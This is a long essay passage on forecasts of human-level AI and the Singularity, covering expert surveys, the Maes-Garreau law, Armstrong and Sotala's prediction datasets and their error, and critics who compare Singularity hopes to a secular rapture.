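Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013, so their survey can be used to estimate how much the choice of respondents matters. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences, 2048 among philosophers and theorists of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the most-cited AI researchers.

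Enthusiasts gave dates about ten years earlier than other respondents. They were also more likely to reply, with 65% of the AGI group answering, compared with 29% of the most-cited researchers and 10% of the Greek association. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and the overall median was 2040, the same as that group's median. The mean was 2081 because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people chose very distant ones.

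The groups differed more about what would happen next. The median member of the AGI group gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within thirty years of matching them, while the median among the most-cited researchers was 50%. Across all groups, the medians were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. These estimates fit the sixteen years Kurzweil left between 2029 and 2045 much better than Yudkowsky's five-hour takeover. The AGI group, which expected machines to match humans soonest, also gave the highest average probability of an existential catastrophe, 24%, compared with 8% among the most-cited researchers.

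The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues report a 2019 survey that put the question to machine-learning researchers in two ways. Some gave the number of years it would take to reach a given probability, while others gave the probability for a given number of years. Waiting times were 57% shorter with the first version. The AGI-09 survey and Sandberg and Bostrom's both asked for years. If the effect was equally large at AGI-09, where respondents put the Turing test 31 years away, the second version would have given a date of about 2081 instead of 2040. Nobody has tested this on that group, so the figure is only an illustration, but a 41-year shift is far larger than the ten-year gap between Müller and Bostrom's groups.

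### What researchers and forecasters expect now

AI Impacts has run the longest series of large surveys since then. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. The date for a 50% chance had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

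That definition is stricter than any the early surveys used for human-level AI, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. Sandberg and Bostrom's participants expected an easier milestone by 2050, so the expected date for comparable AI has moved earlier by more than the eight years between 2050 and 2042.

| Survey | What machines must do | Even odds by |
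|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (2009) | Pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| AGI-09 (2009) | Do Nobel-quality research | 2045 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them | 2060 |
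| AI Impacts (2024) | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts (2024) | Make every occupation automatable | 2098 |

The last two rows are a reason not to rely on a single figure. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably take over every occupation. Yet the researchers' answer for occupations was 56 years later than their answer for tasks, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The change of wording moved the date by almost three times as much as eight years of progress in AI had. But Sarma and colleagues report that the answer for occupations is also getting earlier, having moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 a year later.

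Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it recruited. The answers were also more than eighteen months old when published, which matters when expected dates are shifting by several years at a time.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the human. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

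Those years support Kurzweil's 2045 less than they seem to, because they are conditional. The panel predicted when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. The chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave AGI a 75% chance by 2065, which is 60% without the assumption. If the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it treats several medians as one person's opinion.

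Other forecasters expect AI sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from prediction markets are now in the 2030s.

In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. That definition is much easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, and the poll was small, like the early surveys.

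Most of these dates are too distant to check, but the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for a short-range prediction. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert thought it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

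## Whether the dates reflected wishful thinking

Many transhumanists hoped that the Singularity would save them from dying, and critics suspected that this hope had shaped their forecasts. Critics said that transhumanists dated the Singularity just before their own expected deaths, that they always put AI about twenty years away, and that they had reinvented the Rapture, in which believers rise to heaven without dying. The first two accusations can be checked against birth dates and old forecasts, but the comparison with religion is harder to test because it mostly concerns motives.

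### The Maes-Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her colleagues expected to live forever by downloading their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she collected public predictions of when this would become possible and found that each predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn seventy.

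Maes did not write up her talk or keep the data. Fourteen years later, Kelly (2007) made a new list of Singularity predictions in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, with the birth dates of the people who made them. He named his hypothesis after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. The Maes-Garreau Point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the predictor is still alive. The hypothesis, or Maes-Garreau Law, is that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date.

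Kelly found that half of the people on his list expected the Singularity before they turned 100. This is much weaker evidence of wishful thinking than what Maes reported, because it covers only half the list and because a forty-year-old has sixty years left before turning 100, so almost any near-term forecast would count. Maes's colleagues had all picked dates close to their seventieth birthdays, which is harder to explain as a coincidence.

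Kelly's list was also unreliable. It gave 2004 as Bostrom's date, although Bostrom spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. The figure may come from his 1997 paper, where 2004 is the earliest year in which a supercomputer might reach his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. The list's date for Yudkowsky was 2005, the low end of a range he had since disowned. Its date for Marvin Minsky was 2070, though he had also said AI might take anywhere from five to 500 years.

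Correcting these entries would not always weaken Kelly's case. The high end of Yudkowsky's range was 2020, when he turned 41, so he still expected the Singularity well within his lifetime. Minsky (1927–2016) would have been 143 in 2070, so that entry counts against the law. But no single year represents Minsky's views fairly. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes him in 1961, aged 33, saying that machines might surpass us "within our lifetime". Minsky later recalled thinking, around 1970, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years.

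The list probably left out many people who expected a long wait. Kelly searched for predictions of "the Singularity", so he could easily have missed writers who expected superhuman AI but did not use the word. Someone who thinks the Singularity is two centuries away also has less reason to mention it.

Several forecasts from the earlier sections offer a small test. The ages below are what each man turned, or would turn, in the given year.

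| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Age that year | Predicted date | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1970 | 54 | About 1994 | 78 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 49 | 2005–2030 | 61–86 |
| Moravec | 1998 | 50 | 2020s | 72–81 |
| Kurzweil (Turing test) | 2005 | 57 | 2029 | 81 |
| Kurzweil (Singularity) | 2005 | 57 | 2045 | 97 |
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | 23 | 2005–2020 | 26–41 |
| Goertzel (a target) | 2006 | 40 | 2016 | 50 |

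Kurzweil, Moravec and Good fit Maes's pattern fairly well if one uses Kurzweil's date of 2029. But all three were between 50 and 57 when they made these forecasts, so any date twenty to thirty years away would fall in their seventies or eighties, whatever their reasons for choosing it. Young forecasters such as Yudkowsky are a better test. A man of 22 who wanted only to escape death could wait until the 2050s, but Yudkowsky thought the Singularity would take eighteen years at most.

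If people set their dates by their own deaths, then

years until AI = expected lifespan − age,

and each extra year of age should shorten the predicted wait by a year. If everyone simply adds the same number of years to the present, age should make no difference. Maes's data could not separate these explanations unless her colleagues differed a lot in age.

### Armstrong and Sotala's test

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each of the 95 to a single "median" year. If a forecaster gave a year with 50% probability, Armstrong used that year, and if the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint,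 rounded down. For a collection of expert opinions, he used the median expert's date. Some predictions dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence. He left those dates unadjusted because the list contained few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

For 55 of these predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live, so they compared the predicted date with the forecaster's expected year of death. Twelve predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of that year. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in that window. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

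Armstrong and Sotala's test rules out a strong tendency to predict AI at the very end of one's life. It does not quite test Kelly's law, because a date twenty years before the forecaster's death satisfies the law but counts as a miss in their test. Kelly's law is easier to satisfy, so a forecast that satisfies it is weaker evidence of wishful thinking. All the forecasts in the table above fall before the forecaster's hundredth birthday, including Yudkowsky's, which nobody could have chosen to match his life expectancy.

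AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI. If everyone based their date on the same expected lifespan, the correlation would be −1. A weak effect is still possible, because even if AI Impacts knew the ages behind all 65 predictions in its edited collection, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.23. A few very distant predictions can also distort a correlation. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong mentions that the collection includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

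A better defence of Maes is that the law could be false for predictions about human-level AI but true for predictions about mind uploading. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that her talk was about uploading and Kelly's list was about the Singularity, while the larger collection was about human-level AI. Someone afraid of dying would care more about uploading or the Singularity, because a machine that can do office work would not keep them alive. Nobody has tested this possibility on a good sample.

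Whether Kurzweil's predictions fall within his expected lifetime depends on which event is counted. He would turn 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity, but he thinks medical advances could help him live that long. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him in 2024 predicting "longevity escape velocity" by 2029, after which medical progress will give a diligent person back at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. He would be 81 in 2029, about the age that American men of 57 could expect to reach in 2005, when he was 57 and published his book. Asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years, he answered "Absolutely". He admitted that dying before 2029 would be a setback, and said he would leave instructions, in case that happened, for post-Singularity robots to go through his belongings.

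Kurzweil clearly wants the date to be early, and his date for longevity escape velocity is about as late as he could comfortably accept. But a match between one person's hopes and his forecast is weak evidence of wishful thinking, and his date for human-level AI also follows from his forecasts for hardware and software.

Kelly suggested that people imagine futures they could live to see because they find it hard to picture the world after their own deaths, an explanation that does not depend on hope. He argued that people expected many enormous changes around 2040 because most baby boomers would be dead by then. His arithmetic is loose, since he has them born around 1950 and living about 80 years, which gives 2030.

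### Whether AI was always twenty years away

The other common accusation is that forecasters predict AI late enough to avoid being proved wrong during their careers, but soon enough to make their work seem important. A member of the Extropians' mailing list made a similar complaint in 1997.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for it. They classed 62 predictions as coming from experts, and 21 of these (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts added no value when predicting AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding that experts and non-experts did not visibly differ.

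That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how the person had arrived at the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition or that a non-expert had relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this label, the same as the supposed number of experts. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks were each counted at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert. Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI, counted as a non-expert, while Bostrom, a philosopher, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

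Armstrong then reanalysed the data using AI Impacts' classification of the forecasters:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a great deal, so the original claim about experts was wrong. Armstrong still saw a tendency to choose dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". However, the groups are very small. The AGI researchers' 54% is probably seven people out of thirteen, so one different answer would change it by about eight percentage points.

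Armstrong's way of choosing a median could also have produced part of the cluster. He had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a deadline or a range, which would have a midpoint fifteen years away. This method turns Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, 24 years after he wrote, although Vinge never singled out that year. AI Impacts gives the example of one person who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the method could put their predictions fifty years apart.

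AI Impacts avoided midpoints by recording the earliest year by which a forecaster had said or implied that AI was more likely than not. It also removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. After these removals and a few additions, 65 predictions remained. Their median date was 2037. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar time horizons, apart from six made before 1980. All six predicted AI sooner than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

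AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) presents this as evidence against the common view that past forecasts were unreasonably optimistic. But unreasonably optimistic forecasts could produce roughly the same pattern. If people in both 1995 and 2010 put AI thirty years away, the predicted date moved from 2025 to 2040. The collection cannot show whether this kept happening, because most of its predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

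Muehlhauser also traced 18 of the 65 predictions to a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as the Extropians' and SL4. Another 23 came from a single series of interviews by the transhumanist Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for predictions had connections to the same circles. The collection is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers believed. It is a better guide to transhumanists' views, but the 18 people in the group read one another's emails, so they did not reach their dates independently.

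### When a receding date is a mistake

A date that keeps moving is not always a sign of bad reasoning. Suppose that human-level AI needs one great insight, and that somebody has the same 3.4% chance of finding it every year. The chance of finding it within twenty years is then

1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%.

Suppose the discovery needed for human-level AI has the same chance of being made each year, and a 50% chance of being made within twenty years. If nobody has made it after ten years, the chance of making it in the next twenty is still 50%, so a sensible forecaster would keep answering "about twenty years" until it happened. But the forecaster should become less confident in the assumed yearly chance as the failures add up. Under these assumptions, the chance of no success between the Dartmouth conference in 1956 and 2004 was about 19%, which is low enough to suggest that the yearly chance might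 be smaller than assumed.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "insight" of this kind from "grind", the steady accumulation of work. Forecasters can predict grind much better, and those who expect AI when computers match the brain's computing power are predicting grind. The computing power they are waiting for is fixed, so the predicted wait should shrink by a year each year. If it doesn't, they have overestimated the pace of progress or misjudged how much power is needed. Armstrong and Sotala add that such forecasts often don't show that AI needs no new insight.

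The best way to find out whether a date recedes is to follow the same person over time:

| Forecaster | Event | When he gave a date | Years he thought remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that can design better machines | 1959, 1962, 1970 | About 20, 16, 24 |
| Moravec | Affordable hardware equal to the brain | 1978, 1998, 2009 | 10, 22–31, 20–30 |
| Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test | 2002, 2005, 2024 | 27, 24, 5 |
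| Bukatin | The technology needed for the Singularity | 1998, 2010 | 12–16, 0–4 |

The accusation of wishful thinking fits I. J. Good best. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to about 1994. He admitted that he had little to go on. Moravec also pushed his date back, which is a more serious problem for him because he was extrapolating hardware trends. Kurzweil has other faults as a forecaster, but he has kept his date as it approaches.

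Michael Bukatin, a computer scientist, recalls on his web page *Futurist Thought and Singularity* that in about 1998 he made a "gut-feeling estimate" that technology would reach the level needed for the Singularity between late 2010 and late 2014. He revisited the estimate on 25 December 2010, as that period began. He noted that people tended to push their predictions further into the future as time went on, and said he would try not to.

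He defended the estimate by pointing to improvements in software. Small teams could now quickly assemble programs from components in different languages, and the spread of Python and R had made machine learning accessible to non-specialists. He thought that combining these tools should lead to programs that could program themselves, and that existing computers were already fast enough. But he was now claiming that general AI was technologically possible, and its absence alone could not refute that.

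In May 2020 Bukatin wrote that the Singularity had obviously not happened. A deep learning revolution had started in 2012, within his period, but AI still could not replace software engineers or researchers. He suggested that perhaps somebody only needed to put the existing pieces together. In December 2022, after language models had become able to write reasonably good programs, he thought that "we might be really, really close now".

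Bukatin's original forecast was wrong, but he chose a date near enough that he lived to see the forecast fail. He held to it when the date came and left it on his website afterward. His later remarks are harder to check because they include no year.

### Optimism without wishing

Early dates can arise without hope or a wish to impress because, as AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* points out, people who think AI is close are more likely to work on it. A student who expects human-level AI in two centuries will probably choose another career. Even if everyone formed their opinions without bias, people in the field would on average expect AI too soon. AI Impacts thinks this effect could amount to decades and is stronger for AGI researchers.

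A similar selection happens when people decide whether to publish, because those with surprising views are keener to announce them. Surveys also include people who would otherwise have kept quiet. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar groups and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later, though the difference varied widely. Compared with similar groups' public statements, the median date was 23 years later in Bainbridge's 2005 survey, seven years later in the AGI-09 survey, and two years earlier among the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed.

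These effects can explain why the dates that circulated among transhumanists were earlier than those most academics would have given. They do not require self-deception, and a forecaster who is honest about his feelings may still not realize that those feelings influenced which people he listened to.

### The Singularity as a secular rapture

Critics have called the Singularity "the Rapture of the nerds" so often that Stross and Doctorow used the phrase as the title of a comic novel in 2012. In both the Rapture and the Singularity, the old world is soon to end, people will escape death, and a being far greater than humans will take charge. Some transhumanists also worried about the resemblance. In a 2002 dialogue with Kurzweil, More warned against treating the Singularity as a religious event.

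Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who taught at Berkeley, developed a harsher version of the comparison on his blog in 2007. He objected to what he called "superlative" talk about technology, which promised superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance. He saw these promises as translations of the omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness traditionally attributed to God. He thought they distracted people from political decisions about who pays for real technologies, who benefits and who takes the risks, though he did not object to medical or computing research.

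In a more detailed study, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular works by Moravec, Kurzweil and other enthusiasts with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both he found people who felt alienated in a divided world and expected a new one where the conflict would be resolved and they would live in perfected bodies. The ancient writers believed God guaranteed this outcome, while Moravec and Kurzweil believed evolution did. Geraci also argued that such promises bring researchers prestige and money, a motive unrelated to fear of death.

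The science writer Adam Becker renewed the criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which treats the futures promised in Silicon Valley as a form of technological salvation. His targets include the hope of escaping death, and Kurzweil is one of his examples. Kurzweil has kept boxes of his late father's papers so that a future AI can recreate his father.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil discussed the suggestion that his ideas were a substitute for lost faith. He admitted that there were similarities to religious hopes, but said he had started studying trends because an inventor needs several years to finish a product and has to know what technology will be available by then. This plausibly explains how he began, though he could have acquired other motives later.

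In a 2008 chapter on millennial beliefs, James Hughes, a sociologist who then ran the World Transhumanist Association, placed the Singularity within a long tradition of expecting the world to be transformed. He thought such expectations can move people to useful action, but can also distort their judgement of risk and make them fatalistic. Other transhumanists welcomed the comparison. Lincoln Cannon, who helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and defended Kurzweil's forecast against Paul Allen in 2011, saw no conflict between his religion and his hopes for technology.

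The usual reply was that the resemblance is superficial. Believers in the Rapture expect God to save the faithful, whereas most singularitarians thought that the outcome depended on human work and could be a disaster for everyone. Yudkowsky, for example, feared a careless AI that would not reward people for believing in the Singularity. Critics can answer that apocalypses have always included destruction as well as salvation. That is true, but if both hope and terror count as signs of religion, almost any prediction of a world-changing event will qualify as religious, including an accurate warning of a nuclear war.

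The comparison with religion is more useful for examining how people treat a failed prediction. Religious groups have often responded to a missed date by deciding that the prophecy meant something else. Kurzweil has done something similar with 2045. He kept the year even though the computing power he once said it required fell far behind schedule, and he changed his description of the event. Yudkowsky instead abandoned both his dates and the theory behind them. Both men belonged to the same movement, so a general label such as "religion" does not predict how a given forecaster will react to evidence.

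### What a motive can show

AI Impacts has suggested testing for wishful thinking by asking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a rough check. Its AGI group expected AI soonest but was also the most worried about an existential catastrophe, a combination that wishful thinking alone would not produce. The check is weak because there were only four groups, and because a person can think the risk to humanity is high while still hoping to be among the survivors.

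Even proof of wishful thinking would not show that a date was wrong. Suppose a man is so afraid of death that he would predict AI by 2030 whatever the evidence. His forecast is then equally likely whether AI is coming early or late:

P(forecast | AI comes early) ÷ P(forecast | AI comes late) = 1.

If the forecast of AI by 2030 came from wishful thinking, learning of it should not change our own estimate in either direction. Critics go too far when they treat the forecasters' desire to believe it as evidence that it won't happen.

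A forecaster's motives matter more when he gives no reasons that readers can check. Bukatin's 1998 estimate was a gut feeling, so anyone deciding whether to trust it had to consider what might have influenced him. Kurzweil published his assumptions about the brain, the price of computing and the growth of spending, which readers can check without knowing his age or whether he wants to see his father again. But no measurement supports his choice of a billionfold threshold, so his hopes could have affected the date through that choice without showing in the arithmetic.
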